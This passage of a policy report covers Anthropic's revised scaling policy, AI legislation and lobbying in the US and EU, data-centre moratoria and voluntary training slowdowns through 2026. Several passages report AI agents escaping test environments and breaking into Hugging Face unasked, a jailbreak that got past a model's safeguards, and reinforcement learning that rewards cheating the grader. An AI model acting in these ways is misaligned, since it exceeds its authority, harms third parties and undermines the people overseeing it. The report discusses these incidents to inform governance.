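- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
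- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

In a third situation, where a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These conditions leave out the most likely case, a close race in which at least one company is careless. In that case, Anthropic would have no duty to wait. Even if it were far ahead, a rival could end the delay by catching up. The appendix also depends on information that companies rarely have about each other. Karnofsky expects its benefits and drawbacks to be small.

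Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has changed its starting position. It used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Restraint has therefore lost the advantage of being the default. That advantage often mattered for state and city bans too, because their survival depended partly on who had to act to keep them.

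Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, in April, the company made explicit that it could pause even when the appendix did not require it, and said it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

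Version 3.4 changed the meaning of "highly capable" again. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. The second test would not be met if AI tools made research twice as productive but other sources of progress declined enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic says the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, which is reasonable. But the same definition decides when the competitor appendix applies and when an outside review becomes compulsory, so narrowing it postpones both.

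Version 3.4 also narrowed access to the full Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Other staff receive a version with minimal redactions.

### Candour or a broken promise?

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the competition exception later. They thought it better for the company to drop a commitment it would not follow and explain why. They particularly valued the Risk Reports, because no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They still worried that Anthropic sets its own goals and assesses its own progress, and that other companies might weaken their policies without publishing more in return.

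Mowshowitz also preferred an open reversal to a quiet one, but he called Anthropic's reversal a broken promise that people had relied on. Anthropic staff had defended the policy as a firm commitment. When a critic complained online that the policy did not say when the company would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

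Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, as Karnofsky stresses, but he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas, another employee, went further, saying that he and others had shown poor judgement in presenting the commitments as so ironclad.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines made it seem. Habryka thought the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, and Mowshowitz did not argue that the company should pause just because it had said it would. They object that if a company can gain recruits and goodwill from a promise and then withdraw it without penalty when it becomes burdensome, people have less reason to trust its next promise. Karnofsky worries instead that companies will promise nothing useful if people treat every revision as a betrayal.

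Both concerns are legitimate, but they don't apply equally to every change. A company should be free to correct a badly designed test, but a promise to stop even when stopping hurts the company has little value if the company can drop the promise for that reason. Chris Painter of METR raised a more practical worry, that without a clear threshold, danger might increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

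### A rewrite before the test

The promise was seriously tested once, and Anthropic mostly kept it. In May 2025 the company could no longer rule out that its models needed level 3 safeguards, so it introduced them. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not need to pause, although it had narrowed the security standard the week before. Karnofsky is confident that the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very much like the policy.

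When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it had not declared that any model had crossed either of the two thresholds that Karnofsky expected to force a pause. One was for AI that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and the other was for AI that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". This means Anthropic removed the rule before it had trained a model that the rule prohibited.

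Karnofsky opposed waiting because he thought the deadline might arrive soon, and that abandoning the policy at the last moment would have taught other companies to drop their commitments whenever they became inconvenient. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, so it was not a sudden reaction to one model. But acting early also meant that Anthropic never had to make the public admission that was the main safeguard on its exception. Under version 2.0, it would have had to identify a dangerous model, invoke the exception and explain itself to the government.

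Anthropic's withdrawal of the promise counts as erosion, because the promise was meant to keep risks acceptable as models improved, and the company dropped it before the most dangerous models arrived. The withdrawal may also have been a sensible correction of a rule that nobody would have followed. The promise lasted 29 months, while Anthropic could afford to comply. The companies that limited police facial recognition had given up little revenue, so they had never been under comparable pressure to break their promises.

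Anthropic's amendment process also made the policy fragile. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process is more demanding than the ministerial statement behind England's fracking moratorium, and Karnofsky says the rewrite took a year of effort. But nobody outside the company had a vote, and Anthropic's competitors, customers and critics could not sue to enforce the old version.

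### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and both later added clauses about competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also says it would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

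Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in February 2025, is vaguer. It treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and says that whether the company adopts them may depend on what others do. Anthropic's version 3.0 is closer to this approach than to OpenAI's. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

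Each clause is defensible by itself, because withholding a dangerous model protects fewer people when a similar one is already freely available. But together, the clauses mean that one careless developer could give all three companies a reason to lower their standards, and each could then cite the others. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than that developer limits how far it can lower its own standards, but the developer's standards may be very low.

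Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about voluntary promises. It says in its new policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to have outside bodies oversee every relevant developer and judge whether each one's safety arguments are good enough.

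## Lobbying and lawmaking over limits on AI, 2024 to 2026

When Anthropic called for outside oversight of every major developer, legislators had already spent two years trying to require it by law. They mostly succeeded in requiring developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, but requirements to hold back a dangerous model were mostly dropped during negotiations or after the bills reached the governor.

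### California and New York settle for disclosure

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. The release ban would have turned something like Anthropic's if-then promise into law.

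That July, Anthropic asked in writing that the state punish developers only once a disaster had happened or was imminent, and that it drop a planned new regulator. In August an Assembly committee removed the regulator and most penalties for carelessness that had not yet hurt anyone. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress still opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

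Anthropic fairly clearly influenced the bill's text, because the committee made several of the changes the company had requested. The opponents' influence on Newsom is harder to establish. His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". But exactly a year later he signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so that can't have been his whole objection. SB 53 asks much less of developers, which probably mattered more.

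SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no release ban, shutdown requirement or compulsory audit. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which the companies with the heaviest duties could easily afford, since each has annual revenue above $500 million. The narrower law is still defensible, because Anthropic's experience showed how hard it is to tell whether a model has become dangerous, and a ban on "unreasonable" risk would have left courts to define the term after the fact.

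New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a release ban like the one Newsom had vetoed and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it afterwards. The agreed changes removed the release ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and copied much of California's wording. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and added an oversight office within its financial regulator.

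Technology companies and trade groups had lobbied Hochul for changes. A month before she signed, an industry-funded political group called Leading the Future had named Alex Bores, the Assembly member who co-wrote the bill, as the first politician it would try to defeat. Neither fact proves why she weakened the bill. Matching California spared developers a second set of paperwork, which is a sensible aim regardless of who asks for it. But Hochul and legislative leaders negotiated the cuts in private after both chambers had passed the stronger text, so the public had little chance to object.

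### Europe postpones

After the EU's AI Act became law, companies sought to delay its rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026. In June 2025, *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that the EU was considering a delay because of practical concerns about how the law would work. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules.

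The European Commission at first refused to delay the rules. In November 2025 it proposed starting those for hiring, policing and similar uses once the technical standards were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest. That would be up to 16 months late, two thirds of the delay the companies had wanted. The standards were behind schedule, and companies can't easily comply with requirements that are still being written. The Commission therefore had a good reason for a delay, but it was also under pressure from companies and the American government, and it is difficult to say which counted for more. Its proposal did not delay the main duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

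### The attempt to stop states from regulating

In the United States, AI companies and their allies sought a moratorium on AI regulation. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to shield developers from state AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific rules for ten years, though general laws on fraud, privacy and consumer protection would still have applied.

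Supporters had a serious argument about the burden of complying with many different state laws. State legislators had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and AEI compared them to the 19 state privacy laws that companies already had to follow. It cited an executive at a large technology company who said the firm could be legally defensible under those laws but perhaps never "technically compliant". Even Jared Polis, the Colorado governor who had signed the first broad state AI law, backed a federal moratorium of several years. AEI would have preferred five years to ten, and expected Congress to face more pressure to act once it could no longer leave the problem to the states.

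That last prediction is doubtful. The moratorium had a fixed term but no exit condition, so it would have continued whether or not Congress passed a national law. For ten years, companies that preferred no rules could have avoided most AI-specific rules by blocking a federal bill.

Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the House provision. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas, its main sponsor, and then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted with the majority once they knew they had lost. Still, an industry with a great deal at stake had failed to win a simple majority. Its opponents were also organised, and state officials had a stronger reason to fight than the average citizen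 because they stood to lose their own powers.

Republicans were circulating new preemption wording in November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the attempts since then.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Result by late November 2026 |
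|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | No enforcement of most AI-specific rules for ten years | Senate removed it 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order by President Trump | A Justice Department task force to sue states; loss of some broadband money for states with "onerous" laws | No court ruling on the task force's challenges |
| March 2026 | White House framework for legislation | A "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not enacted |
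| June 2026 | House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | No state rules on developing models for three years | The same sponsors moved to a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Laws like Colorado's invalid where they conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal |
| November 2026 | Trahan's plan for the FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill | Stricter state laws stand; weaker ones give way | Sponsors rewriting the bill |

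Proposals in Congress to limit state AI laws have become much milder. In their June draft, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, offered federal duties in exchange for a three-year halt on state laws, which would have suspended frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The later FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on developers in only three areas (risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports). Under Trahan's November plan, states could exceed the federal standard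 even in those areas.

States regulated AI without waiting for Congress to decide. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly doing so despite the president's order.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they did not start it, since legislators had been debating an overhaul for at least a year. Critics had mocked the original law for wording so broad that it needed an exemption for calculators.

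### Two weeks without Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Participation was voluntary. Trump had backed away from an expected order in May because of concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

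About two weeks later his administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury about a jailbreak that could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had refused to withdraw the models voluntarily because it considered the flaw too narrow to justify doing so. Once the controls applied, Anthropic removed both models from public use worldwide because it could not block only foreign users.

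According to Lau and colleagues, officials initially would lift the controls only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. A customer sued, and four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. The administration restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after Anthropic had blocked the specific jailbreak at issue.

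Judged by the original condition, the restriction eroded within two weeks, but that condition was a bad one, and fixing the known flaw was a reasonable substitute. The episode shows that the American government can take a frontier model off the market within days. A halt to training would be harder to police because training runs are less visible than released models. Trahan complained that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Officials can also reimpose a discretionary restriction without a vote, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to review the case again.

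### The accord of 29 September 2026

Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed incidents in which models had reached outside their test environments. On 29 September Trump and executives from those three companies, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

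- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

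The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The outside assessment goes further than California's SB 53, which has no audit requirement. But a company that ignores the accord breaks no law and faces no fine. None of the four layers requires anyone to stop training or withhold a model, however alarming the auditor's findings. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

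Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

On the same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would mandate safety reviews. A single senator can block such a request, and Cruz objected (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). His objection is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Senators often make these requests expecting an objection, to put their opponents on record.

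Cruz was also negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Earlier in September, Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, combined with preemption of state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block models would have restored something like the release ban that California and New York had dropped. But the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, with no committee action possible before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and Cruz said he was frustrated. Companies could therefore point to a new safety agreement while both routes to a binding one were blocked, at least temporarily.

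### What the money bought

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million on lobbying in 2024, though that covered many subjects besides AI.

Much larger sums then went into elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, according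 to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The most expensive contest was Bores's June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He still lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's spending may have helped keep Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, out of Congress, but the candidate who beat him was not an opponent of regulation.

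Both networks then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal election records that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future made an exception in South Carolina, where it spent over $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

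Results elsewhere were bad for both camps. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $960,000 on an Alabama Republican who lost, though it also spent $600,000 against a Colorado congressman whom voters removed. Most of the $250 million in that headline came from the cryptocurrency industry. Republicans did poorly across the country, and most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost. These defeats are weak evidence of how voters felt about AI.

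Sam Altman of OpenAI concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right about elections, but super PACs like these also aim to frighten legislators, and election results don't show when a legislator quietly drops a bill to avoid an $8 million campaign. The clearest evidence of influence in these years came from much cheaper methods, such as Anthropic's letter about SB 1047.

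### Halting data centres

No government has yet passed a law that stops companies from training more capable models. The closest to a binding halt is a moratorium on data centres, which restricts one of the inputs to training. Towns and counties can impose one with ordinary planning powers, and because a data centre is hard to hide, they can enforce it without expertise in AI.

| Place | What it halts | Planned end |
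|---|---|---|
| St. Charles, Missouri, August 2025 | New data-centre applications | After one year |
| Maine, 2026 (vetoed) | Data centres of 20 megawatts or more | November 2027 |
| Federal bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026 (not passed) | New AI data centres | When Congress has enacted national safeguards |
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio, November 2026 | Data centres using more than 25 megawatts | None |
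| Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio, November 2026 | All data centres | None |

Voters approved the Ohio bans on 3 November 2026, when 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in ten states. The results of 40 of the measures went against data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), though some measures were only advisory. Texas may go further, since its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had urged the sitting governor to halt construction until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

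State and federal halts have been harder to pass. Legislators in at least twelve states proposed them, but only Maine's passed both chambers, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project planned for a former paper mill. The bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez has the most demanding exit condition, since its moratorium would last until Congress passed laws it has so far been unable to agree on. State nuclear moratoria similarly stayed in place for decades pending a federal waste repository. If the bill passed, opponents of a long halt would at least have a reason to help write the required safeguards.

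Older data centre moratoria abroad ended in regulation. Amsterdam stopped approving new data centres in July 2019 and resumed a year later with limits on where companies could build and how much power they could use. Singapore paused new ones in 2019 and began allowing a small number of efficient projects in 2022. Both governments mainly wanted to save land and electricity, and their conditions addressed both.

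American voters have similar worries. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, noise, land use and pressure on the local grid. A company could meet most of these objections without slowing AI by building its own power supply and quieter cooling systems. It could also avoid a local ban by building in the next county. Local bans on new data centres leave existing ones running, and Ohio already has more than 200. Local halts raise the cost of AI development and may delay it, but they would limit total development only if most places with enough power adopted them.

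Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* objects to data-centre moratoria from the left. It calls them a tempting shortcut that borrows the methods of neighbourhood opposition, such as tying up projects in red tape. It warns that moratoria would probably concentrate wealth further, and argues instead for building democratic oversight of AI development.

The essay has a point about the reasons for these halts, since a vote on whether a town should host a noisy building doesn't decide who controls AI or what companies may do with it. But the votes in Ohio were democratic, and they gave residents a say that no federal law had offered. A halt and a law can also go together. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would keep its halt in place until Congress passes a law, although it gives Congress no way to settle the disagreements that have prevented one.

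### Does mild support protect a rule?

In October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, told the pollster AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said too slowly. In Ohio, 71 percent favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

Few voters seem to have put the issue first, however. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, observes that AI was rarely the main issue of the midterm campaign. AP-NORC also asked about the speed of AI in general, without mentioning any rule or cost. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might still oppose a pause that delayed a medical treatment or made a useful service more expensive.

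Broad public support probably helped defeat the ten-year moratorium on state laws. State rules would stay in force unless Congress acted, and senators had to vote publicly on a provision that few of their constituents wanted. Public support helped much less where one person could decide. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after it had passed both chambers, Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium, Hochul negotiated a weaker version of a bill that legislators had already approved, and Cruz needed only to object. None of the four had to persuade a majority, and voters who care only a little about AI are unlikely to punish a governor for a veto.

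Mild support for a limit can also change once its drawbacks become clear, as it did among Virginia's senators over police facial recognition. Data-centre bans may last longer because the people who vote for them live near the sites and will notice if a council reverses them. Laws like SB 53 have no such group of local voters, and their best protection may be that they cost developers little, which gives the companies less reason to oppose them.

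## Voluntary slowdowns since July 2026

While bills to restrain frontier AI stalled in Washington, two of the leading companies began to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. Two months later Anthropic, which in February had withdrawn its promise to pause, postponed the training of its next model.

### Why restraint returned

AI had begun to speed up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and his co-authors, who forecast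 AI progress at the AI Futures Project, had given AI less than a 4 percent chance of having such a large effect by November.

When AI models help build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, people have less time to find and fix one model's faults before the next arrives. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it.

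That month, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. It warns that AI capabilities could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

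The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Starting with the tools was sensible, because the open letter of 2023 had demanded a pause that nobody could verify. It also made the statement easy to sign, since signing committed no company to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

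### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well.

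Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

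Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but governments could have used the time to start building ways to track chips and verify a slowdown, which didn't require a dangerous model to study. The employees were still asking for such tools in 2026.

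Amodei (2026) published the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. It called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build AI safely.

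Amodei outlined a federal law instead of a pause. Under the law, companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could also block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is a considerable change from 2024, when Anthropic asked California not to punish developers before a disaster had happened or was imminent.

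The law would also bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training. An agency could extend this waiting period substantially. The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

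### What Anthropic has stopped, and what continues

Headlines about Anthropic's "pause" covered three measures that restrict different activities.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment before training the next generation, and no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone pretraining further if necessary.

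Smaller research projects continue. Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Their work will include setting up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and cleaning training data and tasks.

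Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has suspended the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. The suspension protects the public from people who would misuse a new model, but it does not stop Anthropic from using that model in its own research.

**Internal use.** For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and admits that it is much shorter than the 60 days he wants in law. Anthropic could adopt the full 60 days alone, but that would put it at a disadvantage to competitors that did not.

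### OpenAI's moving limits

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

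Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

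That criticism is too harsh, because a limit that rises only when safeguards improve can still bind. But the gene-splicing guidelines of the 1970s, which also tied riskier work to stronger safeguards, specified the precautions for each kind of experiment. OpenAI's proposal does not yet include comparable detail.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the fragment of text that comes next. Developers usually work with its logarithm, the loss. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems.

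If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct fragment rose only from about 37 to 47 percent. A small change in the score can therefore accompany a huge change in ability, so a limit set slightly wrong could allow far more than intended. But the measure has an advantage over the capability tests that Anthropic had found ambiguous, because it yields one number, which OpenAI has tracked since at least 2019.

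Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and two main objections. The first was that each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so one company's 0.76 is not comparable with another's. The second was that perplexity describes a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning has added to its abilities. He cited two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

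Companies might solve the first problem by letting an outside evaluator keep a secret test set and score every model on it. The second is harder to fix. Kaplan argued that if an agreement capped only pretraining, companies would expand reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". One danger is that such training rewards cheating the grader misses.

Kaplan's second objection also applies to Anthropic's own delay, which postpones pretraining while other work continues. Moving staff out of the reinforcement learning team reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

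### How much time the steps buy

The AI Futures Project has modelled how much each measure would delay later milestones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

That is 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The rest is made up because pretraining is only one source of progress. Researchers can keep testing ideas on a small scale and improving existing models, and the postponed run can use whatever they discover. Amodei's statement that Anthropic will not recover most of the delay may still be correct if he meant the date of the next model. The AI Futures Project estimated when AI would become dangerous, which depends on much more than that date.

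The waiting period has more effect if companies maintain it, because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a similar calculation on the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model but measured the delay to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project measured the delay to two earlier milestones: when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, and when AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

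| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The figures differ mainly because they refer to different milestones. A company that has to wait continues its research with its previous model, which is slightly worse, so the work takes a little longer and the lost time accumulates on the way to later milestones.

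As a simplified example, suppose AI help doubles the speed of research every six months. Researchers whose best model is 14 days out of date would then work about 5 percent more slowly, and a year's worth of progress would take them about 20 days longer. With a model 60 days out of date, they would work about 20 percent more slowly and lose roughly three months. The waiting period matters more as progress accelerates, because the new model is then further ahead of the old one.

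Neither version would gain the year or two that Amodei hoped for. In Gould and Bostock's calculation, each day of a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about two days. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months, and probably longer, since each day of waiting produced less delay in the 60-day case than in the 14-day one. Amodei's proposed agency could impose a wait that long, but Anthropic's experiment falls far short of that.

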